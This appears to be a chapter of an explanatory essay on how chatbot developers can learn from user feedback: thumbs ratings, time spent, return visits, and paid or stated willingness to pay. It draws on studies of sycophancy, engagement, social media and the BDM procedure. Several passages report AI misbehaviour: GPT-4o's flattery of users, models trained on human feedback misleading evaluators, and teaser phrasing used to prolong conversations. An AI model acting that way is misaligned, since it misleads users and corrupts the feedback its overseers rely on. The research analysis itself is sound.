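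The judge can prevent this bias by favouring the more surprising answer when both pass. If a guess of 0% wins about 42% of the times it passes, and a guess of +10% about 83%, all guesses are equally rewarding, because any guess then wins about 21% of the time overall. The guesser still makes mistakes, but they no longer lean towards what the judge expected. The judge loses nothing, because the rule applies only when the two answers are equally credible.

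Telling the truth is also the informed chatbot's best strategy. A true answer always passes the check. A false answer that is more surprising than the truth wins more often when it passes, but not often enough to make up for the times it fails. In this example the judge picks the informed chatbot 79% of the time. That rises to 89% for a judge whose rough idea is off by at most 2.5 points, and falls to 67% for one who may be off by 10. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other selection rule or form of debate between the chatbots would do better.

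Sycophantic errors return when true answers cluster near the middle of the range, because a surprising answer is then more suspicious. They also return when one chatbot has a better reputation than the other. If the judge starts out 60% confident that a particular chatbot is the informed one, but that chatbot is guessing, it will keep its guesses between about −6.7% and +6.7%. The less trusted chatbot would still guess across the whole range. Errors made by a model from a company with a strong reputation might therefore be harder to spot, because they sound more reasonable.

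The way the developer turns judgements into rewards also matters. If it asked judges how likely each chatbot was to be informed and set rewards in proportion, two plausible answers would have to earn the same reward, which has the same effect as the coin toss. In the model, answering truthfully earns more reward because the judge makes a choice and can favour the surprising answer.

Real raters may not do that. The voters in Chatbot Arena who preferred validation of invalid moral claims leaned the opposite way, and the model doesn't account for a judge who enjoys being agreed with. It also has other equilibria, including an uninformative babbling equilibrium. Still, it suggests that when raters say two answers seem equally credible, a developer could try giving slightly more reward to the one they would have found less likely beforehand.

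### The case for user feedback

Even in its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI says that the thumbs signal is often useful and that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This fits Crawford and Sobel's model of raters who lean towards approval, because flattery can explain an undeserved thumbs-up but is unlikely to explain an undeserved thumbs-down.

The main exceptions are appropriate answers that disappointed the user. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias.

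Users also know things that hired annotators don't. An annotator can tell whether a recipe is clear, for example, but doesn't know that the user has no oven. For many everyday requests, the quality of an answer depends mostly on the user's needs. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the people using the chatbot.

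Hired raters aren't immune to a persuasive model either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three groups, and the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF showed the largest overall preference for agreeable answers. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. But the model usually has no information about individual hired raters, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but not tricks for a particular susceptible person.

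Users' complaints also helped to expose and end GPT-4o's sycophancy, which their clicks had helped to cause. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, and a single undeserved compliment may be pleasant, but someone who has received ten in a row can recognise the pattern and describe it.

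A developer can use this difference by investigating answers that get a thumbs-down and giving thumbs-ups little weight as a reward. Meta's results suggest that a small weight can be tolerable. At a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and the chatbot did not repeatedly say goodbye, but helpfulness fell slightly and safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points. Han and colleagues could see these trade-offs because they measured helpfulness and safety separately from hearts. OpenAI had no comparable measure of sycophancy when it released its update.

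## Time spent and return visits as evidence of value

A thumbs-up takes a second, but someone who spends an hour with a chatbot could have spent that hour on something else. If signals are more credible when people give up more to send them, engagement (messages sent, minutes spent and return visits) should be better evidence of value than ratings.

### The case for counting minutes

The time required deters most people who would give a false rating. Someone may leave a heart to be polite, but few people would talk to a chatbot for an hour for that reason, and there is usually no audience to impress. Faking engagement at scale would take many accounts and hours, and outsiders have little reason to try when only the company sees the data. An hour of use also seems to be less of a burden for satisfied users, who get something in return, than for dissatisfied ones, as the single-crossing condition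 requires.

Engagement is also consistent with users' explicit feedback. At Meta, new users' first-day hearts and thumbs-ups were associated with higher odds of being active in the second week. Han and colleagues found that the odds were 7% lower when the share of messages with a thumbs-down was ten percentage points higher. If half of new users would otherwise stay, the lower odds correspond to about 48% staying, compared with 52% for a similar increase in hearts.

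These links are weak, and Han and colleagues controlled for only a few other differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day. They also warn that retention can be hard to predict from individual answers. A user who returns after a week has usually read many answers, and the visit doesn't show which ones brought the user back.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defends return visits as a measure of value on the grounds that people come back to a product they find useful. This assumes that people decide to spend the time. Workers in Spence's signalling model weigh the cost of education against the wage before they enrol, but someone who opens an app for five minutes and doesn't notice until forty have passed did not decide to spend that time.

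### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a user who spends more time on a platform than they want to with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to visit a platform, knowing what a visit is likely to be worth. Once there, the user looks at one item after another. If an item hooks the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

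Let $v$ be the value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested, and $W$ the value of whatever else the user could do in that time. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability $q$, and the item hooks the impulsive self with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". If the user visits at all, the average session length $T$ and the user's average net benefit $S$ are

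$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the time until the reflective self wants to stop. The second covers the extra time the user spends because the impulsive self keeps going.

Suppose each item is a one-minute video worth 2 to an interested user, a minute elsewhere is worth 1, and $q$ is 0.8. The reflective self then wants five videos on average, for a net benefit of 5. Each further video wastes a minute and reduces the net benefit by 1.

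| Chance that a video hooks the user ($p$) | Average session | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 minutes | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 minutes | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 minutes | 1 |
| 0.9 | No visit | 0 |

As the videos become more moreish, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them. At a probability of 0.9, a visit would do more harm than good, so the user stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest sessions, which last ten minutes in this example, leaves the user with no benefit.

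Better videos would also lengthen sessions. If nothing hooked the impulsive self and $q$ rose to 0.875, the average session would last eight minutes and the net benefit would be 8. A platform that knew only that the average session lasted eight minutes couldn't tell whether the user's net benefit was 8 or 2.

The platform in this model wants its users to be happy and doesn't care about advertising revenue. It still harms them because it assumes that their behavior reflects what they want. A company with good intentions could make the same mistake with a chatbot.

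Sessions can also get longer because each item is less useful. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. This is a particular problem for chatbots, since a wrong answer often leads to more messages. The thousands of repeated and reworded requests in Hong and colleagues' logs would look like healthy engagement to a developer who only counted messages.

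Engagement is a fair guide to value when no content leaves people with a strong urge for more and all content is worth about the same. The second condition clearly fails for a chatbot that one person uses to pass the time and another uses to understand a diagnosis.

### Why visits are better evidence than minutes

In the model, the impulsive self can prolong a visit but can't start one. Counting visitors therefore reveals something that average session length hides.

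Suppose half of 100 users are busy, and their time elsewhere is worth 1.4 a minute instead of 1. When the chance of a hook is 0.5, everyone visits for six minutes on average. If that chance rises to 0.75, the busy users can expect to lose by visiting, so they stop, while the rest stay for eight minutes. The average session is a third longer, but half as many people visit, and total viewing falls from 600 minutes to 400.

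Total minutes also give extra weight to heavy users. Suppose 98 people use a chatbot for ten minutes a day and two people use it for five hours. An update lets the 98 finish their tasks in nine minutes but keeps the other two talking for an extra hour each. Total daily use rises from 1,580 minutes to 1,602, and the number of daily visitors stays at 100. A developer would see a small improvement in engagement, although the whole increase comes from two people whose use may need attention.

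Interruptions can help distinguish the two selves. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a break will have little effect on users who are still interested but will let those who are merely hooked leave. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders to take a break during long sessions. If many people stopped at the reminder, that would suggest they had been staying on impulse, though some might have finished.

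In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes and Kanoria (2024) analyse a recommendation system that can't observe how much users benefit. In their model, optimising engagement can greatly reduce that benefit. But a sufficiently far-sighted platform can get close to the best possible result on both engagement and user benefit by recommending a mix of popular and niche items at first and learning from users' choices.

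### What Twitter showed people and what they wanted

In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether a user would, for example, reply to, repost or linger on them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether it chose the tweets people wanted.

The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

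Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the most recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24), and they left people feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

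The comparison controls for the accounts people chose to follow, so a taste for angry accounts can't explain the difference. People slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices overall, so the study doesn't show that the ranking is worthless. The gap appeared mainly in political tweets, which can hold people's attention by annoying them. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured only one point in time.

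Milli and colleagues also reordered the roughly 20 tweets each person had seen, putting the ones the person said they wanted first. The new top ten contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's choices, mostly because it dropped tweets from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. Asking people what they want removes some of the effects of impulse, but not the prejudices they endorse.

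### How much use comes from poor self-control

A tweet can hold someone's attention without their wanting more like it, but that doesn't show how much of their total use they would rather avoid. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate this amount from an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

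Some participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. 89% used the feature without being paid to, and average app use in this group was 22 minutes a day lower than in the control group. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who already used the apps exactly as much as they wanted would have little reason to pay to restrict their own use.

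Another group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. During the three weeks of payments, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. Six weeks after the payments ended, the difference was still 12 minutes a day. Use had become partly a habit, so return visits may reflect how much people used an app last month as well as what they get from it now.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes a day less, if they had no self-control problems. The reduction varied widely, from less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%, so a developer can't correct for self-control problems by subtracting a third from everyone's minutes.

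The estimate has limitations. The experiment took place during the pandemic, and the researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements. They also guided participants through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. But the estimate rose when the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble the American population.

People can overuse a product that still does more good than harm. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from poor self-control at about $20 billion a year in the United States, but cite estimates of $50 billion to over $300 billion for the yearly benefit from a single platform. Paying people to cut their use improved their reported well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations. So most of the time people spent on these apps was probably worth something to them, but an increase in that time could still come from use they regretted.

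### Users who wish a product didn't exist

Even people with perfect self-control may use something that leaves them worse off. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students first named the payment they would need to quit alone, then the payment they would need if the other participating students at their university were also being paid to quit. Finally, they said whether they would want to be paid, or would pay, to have all participants quit, themselves included. Their answers could have real consequences, because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university.

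| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others are quitting | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

A student may dislike TikTok but still use it because they dislike being the only person without it even more. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they still used a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common reason was fear of missing out. Such a student's daily visits are deliberate and may continue for years, but they show only that the student prefers using TikTok to being left out.

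Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so the shares may differ among users in general. To check that students weren't just hostile to technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps. Students wanted a substantial payment before they would agree to everyone losing those apps.

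Like a map and unlike TikTok, a chatbot is often just as useful to someone whether or not other people use it, as when they ask about their lab results. But a student might use a chatbot for essays mainly because classmates do, while preferring that nobody did. Return visits would then rise as more classmates joined, even if the answers didn't improve. A developer could check for this by asking users whether they would give up the chatbot if their classmates or competitors did too.

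### Return rates at OpenAI

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track ChatGPT's use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at a company whose researchers had cared more about impressive demonstrations than about how often people used its products. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

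OpenAI used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow many candidate versions of its GPT-4o update to a handful, then chose one partly because users returned to it at a higher rate. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to that version's flattery and its habit of trying to keep conversations going.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits should be a more reliable measure than time spent, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. In the model, this self also knows what a visit is worth. But if a chatbot persuades a user that their business plan is brilliant, the user will overestimate the value of its advice and come back, without any failure of self-control. Counting visits instead of minutes therefore helps with impulsive use but not with approval that the chatbot has induced.

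OpenAI has since distanced itself from measuring time. In August 2025, it said that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign of success. In January 2026, it announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test advertisements, and promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

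Neither statement rules out trying to increase visits. OpenAI said in August that it still tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, and two months later it set the goal of 5% more daily users. Advertising gives a company another reason to want more use, since it can show more ads to people who visit more often. OpenAI has also acted against some habits that prolong conversations. It reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. A teaser at the end of an answer is a clear example of moreishness, because it can win another message without making the answer more useful.

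### Heavy use and well-being

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the effects of ChatGPT on its users in the autumn of 2024. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers expected the new voice mode to matter, but it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations also had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names.

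This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them. People who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more, and some might have felt worse without it. But either explanation weakens engagement as a measure of value, because more minutes would indicate either more harm or, partly, how unhappy the users were to begin with.

OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million people, based on the user numbers behind its other estimates. If each user counts once, this group is too small to change an average much, but it has more weight in a total of minutes or messages.

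### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it briefly removed the option to choose older models. Many users were distraught at losing GPT-4o. "I lost my only friend overnight," wrote one user quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Bringing Back More Parasocial Version of ChatGPT*. OpenAI soon restored the model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that people could form powerful attachments to a model without having delusions.

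In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and users protested again. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, or perhaps 100,000 people (Fortune, 2026). Some users complained that its replacement, GPT-5.2, had a colder personality.

Some users' attachment to GPT-4o was hardly performative. They had kept choosing it when a newer model was the default, and some risked ridicule by publicly admitting that they were grieving for a chatbot. Both are much stronger evidence of sincerity than a thumbs-up. They also show that losing the model hurt these users, which gives a developer a reason to retire models gradually even if it thinks the attachment was unhealthy.

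Users' protests over losing GPT-4o are weak evidence that its answers were good. Suppose the model helped one person through a bereavement and convinced another that only it understood them. Both would come back every day and protest when it disappeared, so their protests wouldn't show which of them it had helped. The way OpenAI trained GPT-4o adds to the doubt. A news report quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes training on comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Prerelease versions trained heavily in this way improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Users may have grown attached to the qualities that this training strengthened.

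Some such attachment may be genuine rather than induced. A person who knows that GPT-4o flatters them, and still wants its company in the evening, may genuinely endorse it as company, but they would be a poor guide to whether it gives sound medical advice. A developer who treats that person's loyalty as approval of everything the model says would train the next model to flatter people who came for advice.

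## Money as evidence of preference

People seldom spend money without deciding to, though they can lose track of time. A payment can also be for a single answer, whereas loyalty to a chatbot covers everything it does. Economists often measure preferences by willingness to pay, which is the most money a person would give up for an improvement. For a chatbot, that could be the most a user would pay to receive the better of two answers.

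The amount someone would pay for an answer shows how strongly they prefer it, which a vote does not. In the earlier example, 100 raters chose A by 70 to 30, although 40 of them only liked its friendlier tone and the other 60 split evenly on content. If those 60 would each pay $1 for the answer they chose, and the 40 would each pay 5 cents for the friendlier tone, the $1 amounts would cancel out and A would lead by only 2 cents per rater. Someone with no preference can name zero instead of picking a side. People whose approval is mild still count for a little, whereas a fixed price on a thumbs-up button would keep them from clicking it.

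Asking raters to state an amount of money is enough to learn how strongly they prefer something. But only making them actually pay that amount deters false reports, because a false report then costs them money.

### What comparisons leave out

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons between answers can't always identify the model a developer would most want. Comparisons are ordinal data, which rank answers without showing how much better one is than another. Amounts of money are cardinal data, so an improvement worth $5 counts five times as much as one worth $1.

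In one example, two models answer three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better style on the other two, and each of those improvements is worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far more valuable overall.

The proof uses only two prompts. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B writes the better birthday greeting. A developer building a health service would prefer A, and one building a greeting-card service would prefer B. Both agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they would record identical comparisons. A training method that uses only these comparisons must select the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on those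 as well.

The theorem shows that such methods can fail, but not how often they do. Training often makes some answers better and others worse, whereas comparisons would be enough to find the better model if it gave the better answer to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. By their measure, the model had improved on average by the end but had got worse on 27% of the examples.

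The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't measure how much an improvement matters, because it calculates the gap between two answers' scores from the share of raters who choose each one, and that share only measures agreement. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would give both improvements about the same score. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any two answers, so developers can't observe the share directly.

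A developer could instead ask people which model they prefer as a whole. That would settle the matter, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that someone might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

### Training on stated amounts

Whitfill and Slocum collected cardinal data by asking five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. The labellers reported anecdotally that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer.

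The amounts look sensible in the published examples. One labeller valued a proper explanation of data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. The value was only 0.13 when both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly and one was more formal and informative.

To test whether the amounts contained more than noise, the researchers trained one model on choices and another on amounts, then had each predict amounts it hadn't seen. The average squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. Some of this advantage may arise because only that model had learned the scale the labellers used.

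A better test is whether the amounts lead to a model people prefer. In one experiment, labellers considered pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, few enough for them to say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. In those, the amounts led to an acceptable choice 92% of the time and the choices 33% of the time. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either model was acceptable when a labeller liked both equally.)

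Whitfill and Slocum also trained Mistral-7B on their full dataset.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer labellers preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only where the answers differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only where they differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests | 3.8% | 5.9% |

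The model trained on amounts agreed with labellers about as often as the other model, but it did better on the pairs labellers cared about and worse on matters of style. This shift is useful for a developer who worries that training rewards tone over content, though it is modest. Wins against GPT-4 rose by more than half, but both models still lost nearly every time.

In a further experiment with simulated labels, training on amounts for 2,000 steps produced better results than training on choices for 14,000. The researchers infer that amounts would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many amounts as choices. But the simulated amounts were exact, unlike those a person would give, so the result is closer to a best case.

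The labellers in the main dataset never paid the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge this and write that collecting the money would be ideal. Without payment, naming $10 took a labeller no more effort than naming $1. The results are therefore evidence that strength of preference is useful in training, but not that having to pay keeps raters honest.

### How far stated amounts exceed real ones

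People usually say they would pay more than they do pay, a difference that economists call hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both amounts for the same product or service. On average, the stated amount was 21% higher than the real one.

Other reviews have found much larger gaps. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 valuation studies, puts the stated amount at about twice the real one, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* puts it at 3.2 times across 159 comparisons. One reason may be that Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at things people buy for themselves, while earlier reviews, they note, concentrated on public goods such as environmental protection. Few people have bought a single improvement to a chatbot's answer, so none of these figures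 applies directly to chatbot feedback. The gap there may well be above 21%, since research that Schmidt and Bijmolt cite found more bias when people had trouble judging how useful a product would be.

If raters exaggerate some amounts more than others, a developer can pick the wrong model. Exaggerating every amount by the same percentage wouldn't matter, because the developer needs only the relative size of the improvements. Suppose one model corrects a mistake worth $10 to users, and another makes twelve small improvements worth $1 each. The second model is better, $12 to $10. But if raters overstate the large amount by 60% and the small ones by 10%, the totals become $16 and $13.20, and the first model looks better. This pattern is plausible because Schmidt and Bijmolt found that hypothetical bias was greater for more valuable products. They suggest that people may name high prices they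 couldn't afford.

Stated amounts are also easier to sway than actual payments. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that seeing a price beforehand influenced how much people said they would pay when the decision was hypothetical, but not when it was real. A developer who includes an example such as "$5" in the instructions to raters might therefore get many answers near $5.

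### Making the amount binding

If people were charged whatever they said they would pay, they would understate the amount. Someone who valued an improvement at $3 would say $2, hoping to save a dollar. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure, published in 1964, removes this incentive by setting the price independently of what people say.

Suppose a user values an improvement at $3. They first state the most they would pay, which is their bid. The developer then draws a price at random, say between $0 and $6. If the price is no higher than the bid, the user must buy the improvement at the drawn price. If the price is higher, they can't buy it. The table shows what the user gains or loses with different bids.

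| Price drawn | Bids $2 | Bids $3 (honest) | Bids $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Gains $2.00 | Gains $2.00 | Gains $2.00 |
| $2.50 | No purchase | Gains $0.50 | Gains $0.50 |
| $4.00 | No purchase | No purchase | Loses $1.00 |
| $5.50 | No purchase | No purchase | No purchase |

If an improvement is worth $3 to a user, bidding $5 instead of $3 changes the outcome only when the developer draws a price between $3 and $5, and the user then pays more than the improvement is worth to them. Bidding $2 changes the outcome only when the price is between $2 and $3, and the user then misses a bargain. Neither bid does better than $3 at any price.

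The penalty for a wrong bid depends on its size. If every price from $0 to $R$ is equally likely, a person who values the improvement at $v$ and bids $b$ loses, on average,

$$\frac{(b - v)^2}{2R}$$

compared with bidding honestly. In this example, $R$ is 6, so bidding $5 costs the user 33 cents on average and bidding $2 costs 8 cents. Bidding $3.50 costs only 2 cents. The procedure gives people a good reason to avoid large errors but little reason to think hard about small ones.

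People also have to understand the rules. Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, tested the procedure on a card that participants could exchange for $2 in cash. The procedure still failed to recover that value, and they traced the failure to participants who had misunderstood the game. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the result in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. They describe the suspected mistake as treating the procedure like an ordinary auction, in which your own bid sets the price. Since people can misreport the value of even $2 in cash, a developer should let users practise before asking them to bid on something as vague as a better answer.

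The procedure is also hard to apply to chatbots, because a user who has read both answers already has the better one and has no reason to pay for it. A developer could instead let people try two versions of a chatbot for a week and then bid for a month's use of the one they prefer. This would measure their preference between whole models, which comparisons of single answers can't always do, but each person would provide one bid instead of hundreds of judgements.

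The other problem with binding payments is that hired labellers judge answers to other people's questions. A labeller may rightly think that correcting a stranger's medical advice is worth $100, but be unwilling to pay that much of their own money for it. An honest labeller might therefore bid close to zero for the most important correction in the dataset. An amount that a labeller states but doesn't have to pay is a judgement of importance expressed in dollars. Binding bids make more sense for users, who benefit from the better answer themselves.

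### Hotel reviews with and without a booking

Travel websites offer evidence of how a payment requirement affects false reports outside the laboratory. When Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) did the research for *Promotional Reviews*, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. Genuine guests who booked through Expedia had already met this requirement. A faker had to pay for a room with a credit card, which identified them to Expedia and made them easier to catch.

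The researchers looked for differences between the two sites that were larger for hotels with more to gain from cheating. They expected independent hotels with small owners to gain most and branded chain hotels with large owners to gain least. They didn't try to identify individual fake reviews, because a good fake looks like a real review.

Suppose 36% of independent hotels' reviews on TripAdvisor give five stars, compared with 30% on Expedia, while for chains the figures are 32% and 30%. The 2-point difference for chains might mean that TripAdvisor's users are more generous. The difference for independents is 4 points larger, which suggests that some independent hotels are posting favorable reviews of themselves. Mayzlin and colleagues also controlled for many observable features of the hotels.

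An independent hotel with a small owner had an estimated seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next to an independent with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour. The average hotel had 120 reviews on the site, including 37 with five stars and 30 with one or two.

The estimates would be wrong if TripAdvisor's users liked small independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. That could explain the extra praise, but it less naturally explains the extra criticism of the hotels next door. The study also measures manipulation on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia, so it doesn't show that Expedia was free of fake reviews. A booking requirement probably deters false criticism better than false praise, because a hotelier who books a room in their own hotel gets much of the money back, while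 one who attacks a rival has to pay the rival for a room.

Sellers can also cover a reviewer's costs. UC Davis' *Inside the Underground Market for Fake Amazon Reviews* describes Facebook advertisements that invited people to buy a product on Amazon, write a positive review and get a full refund. The reviewer really buys the product but gives up only a little time, and the review looks like any other customer's. UCLA Anderson Review reports on research into about 1,500 products whose sellers solicited fake reviews in this kind of market. Ratings and sales typically rose for a short time, and then disappointed buyers left poor ratings.

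A chatbot company that accepted ratings only from paying subscribers would face the same weakness. The rule would stop people from rating from a thousand free accounts, but a vendor or fan group could refund the subscriptions of anyone who voted its way. The company would have to look for signs of reimbursement, because its payment records wouldn't show whether someone had repaid the subscriber.

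### Talking people into paying

Even a real payment from a person's own money can reflect someone else's influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to give money away. After a text conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest.

Some participants talked with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Others talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The conversations typically lasted ten minutes.

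Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI increased both the share of people who donated and the amount that donors gave.

The donations weren't necessarily a mistake. Someone who donates after learning what a charity does with £1 may have been well informed rather than flattered or misled, but we can't tell which from the payment alone. In the same researchers' experiments on political opinions, inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People who can't tell when a chatbot is misleading them can't take that into account when they decide what to pay.

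About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. People may have forgotten the conversation, and they may not have regretted the first gift. Still, the first donation poorly predicted what they would do once the persuader was gone.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the stakes as low, and it's easier to give away part of an unexpected £1 than to pay £20 a month. The experiment also concerned a charity, not the chatbot's own answers. It therefore shows that a person can be talked into giving up money, but not how much a chatbot could get people to pay for bad advice.

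The BDM procedure has the same limitation, because it rewards people for reporting their beliefs accurately but doesn't correct those beliefs. If a chatbot persuades a user that a business plan worth $3 to them is worth $5, the user's best bid, given that belief, is $5.

### Who can afford to pay

The most obvious objection to using money is that it gives more weight to the rich. Suppose a good answer saves a student and a consultant an hour each, and the student would pay $2 for it and the consultant $40. A developer who added up the amounts would let one consultant outweigh 19 students. A chatbot trained this way would get better at the tasks of people with money to spare.

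Whitfill and Slocum avoid much of this problem by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. If one labeller names $1 and $4 for two improvements and another names $10 and $40, the two labellers then count equally. The rescaling also limits the influence of a single very large amount. In a set of 100 comparisons, a labeller who names a sum for one improvement and zero for the rest gives that improvement a rescaled value of about 10, whatever the sum.

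Rescaling also removes differences that have nothing to do with wealth. A person who asks a chatbot about cancer treatment has more at stake than one who asks about film trivia, and would name larger amounts even if they had the same income. After rescaling, those higher stakes no longer give the first person's judgments more weight. Whitfill and Slocum avoid having to balance people's interests by treating the developer's preference as the only one that matters, with labellers helping to measure it. That is reasonable when hired labellers judge answers to other people's questions, but less satisfactory when users judge answers that affect their own lives.

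A developer could instead give everyone the same budget of credits to spread over many answers. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying fixed budgets. Credits wouldn't favour the rich, and exaggerating the value of one answer would leave a user with fewer credits for the others. But this deters exaggeration only among people who care about many answers. A vendor's supporters, for example, would spend all their credits on the vendor's model.

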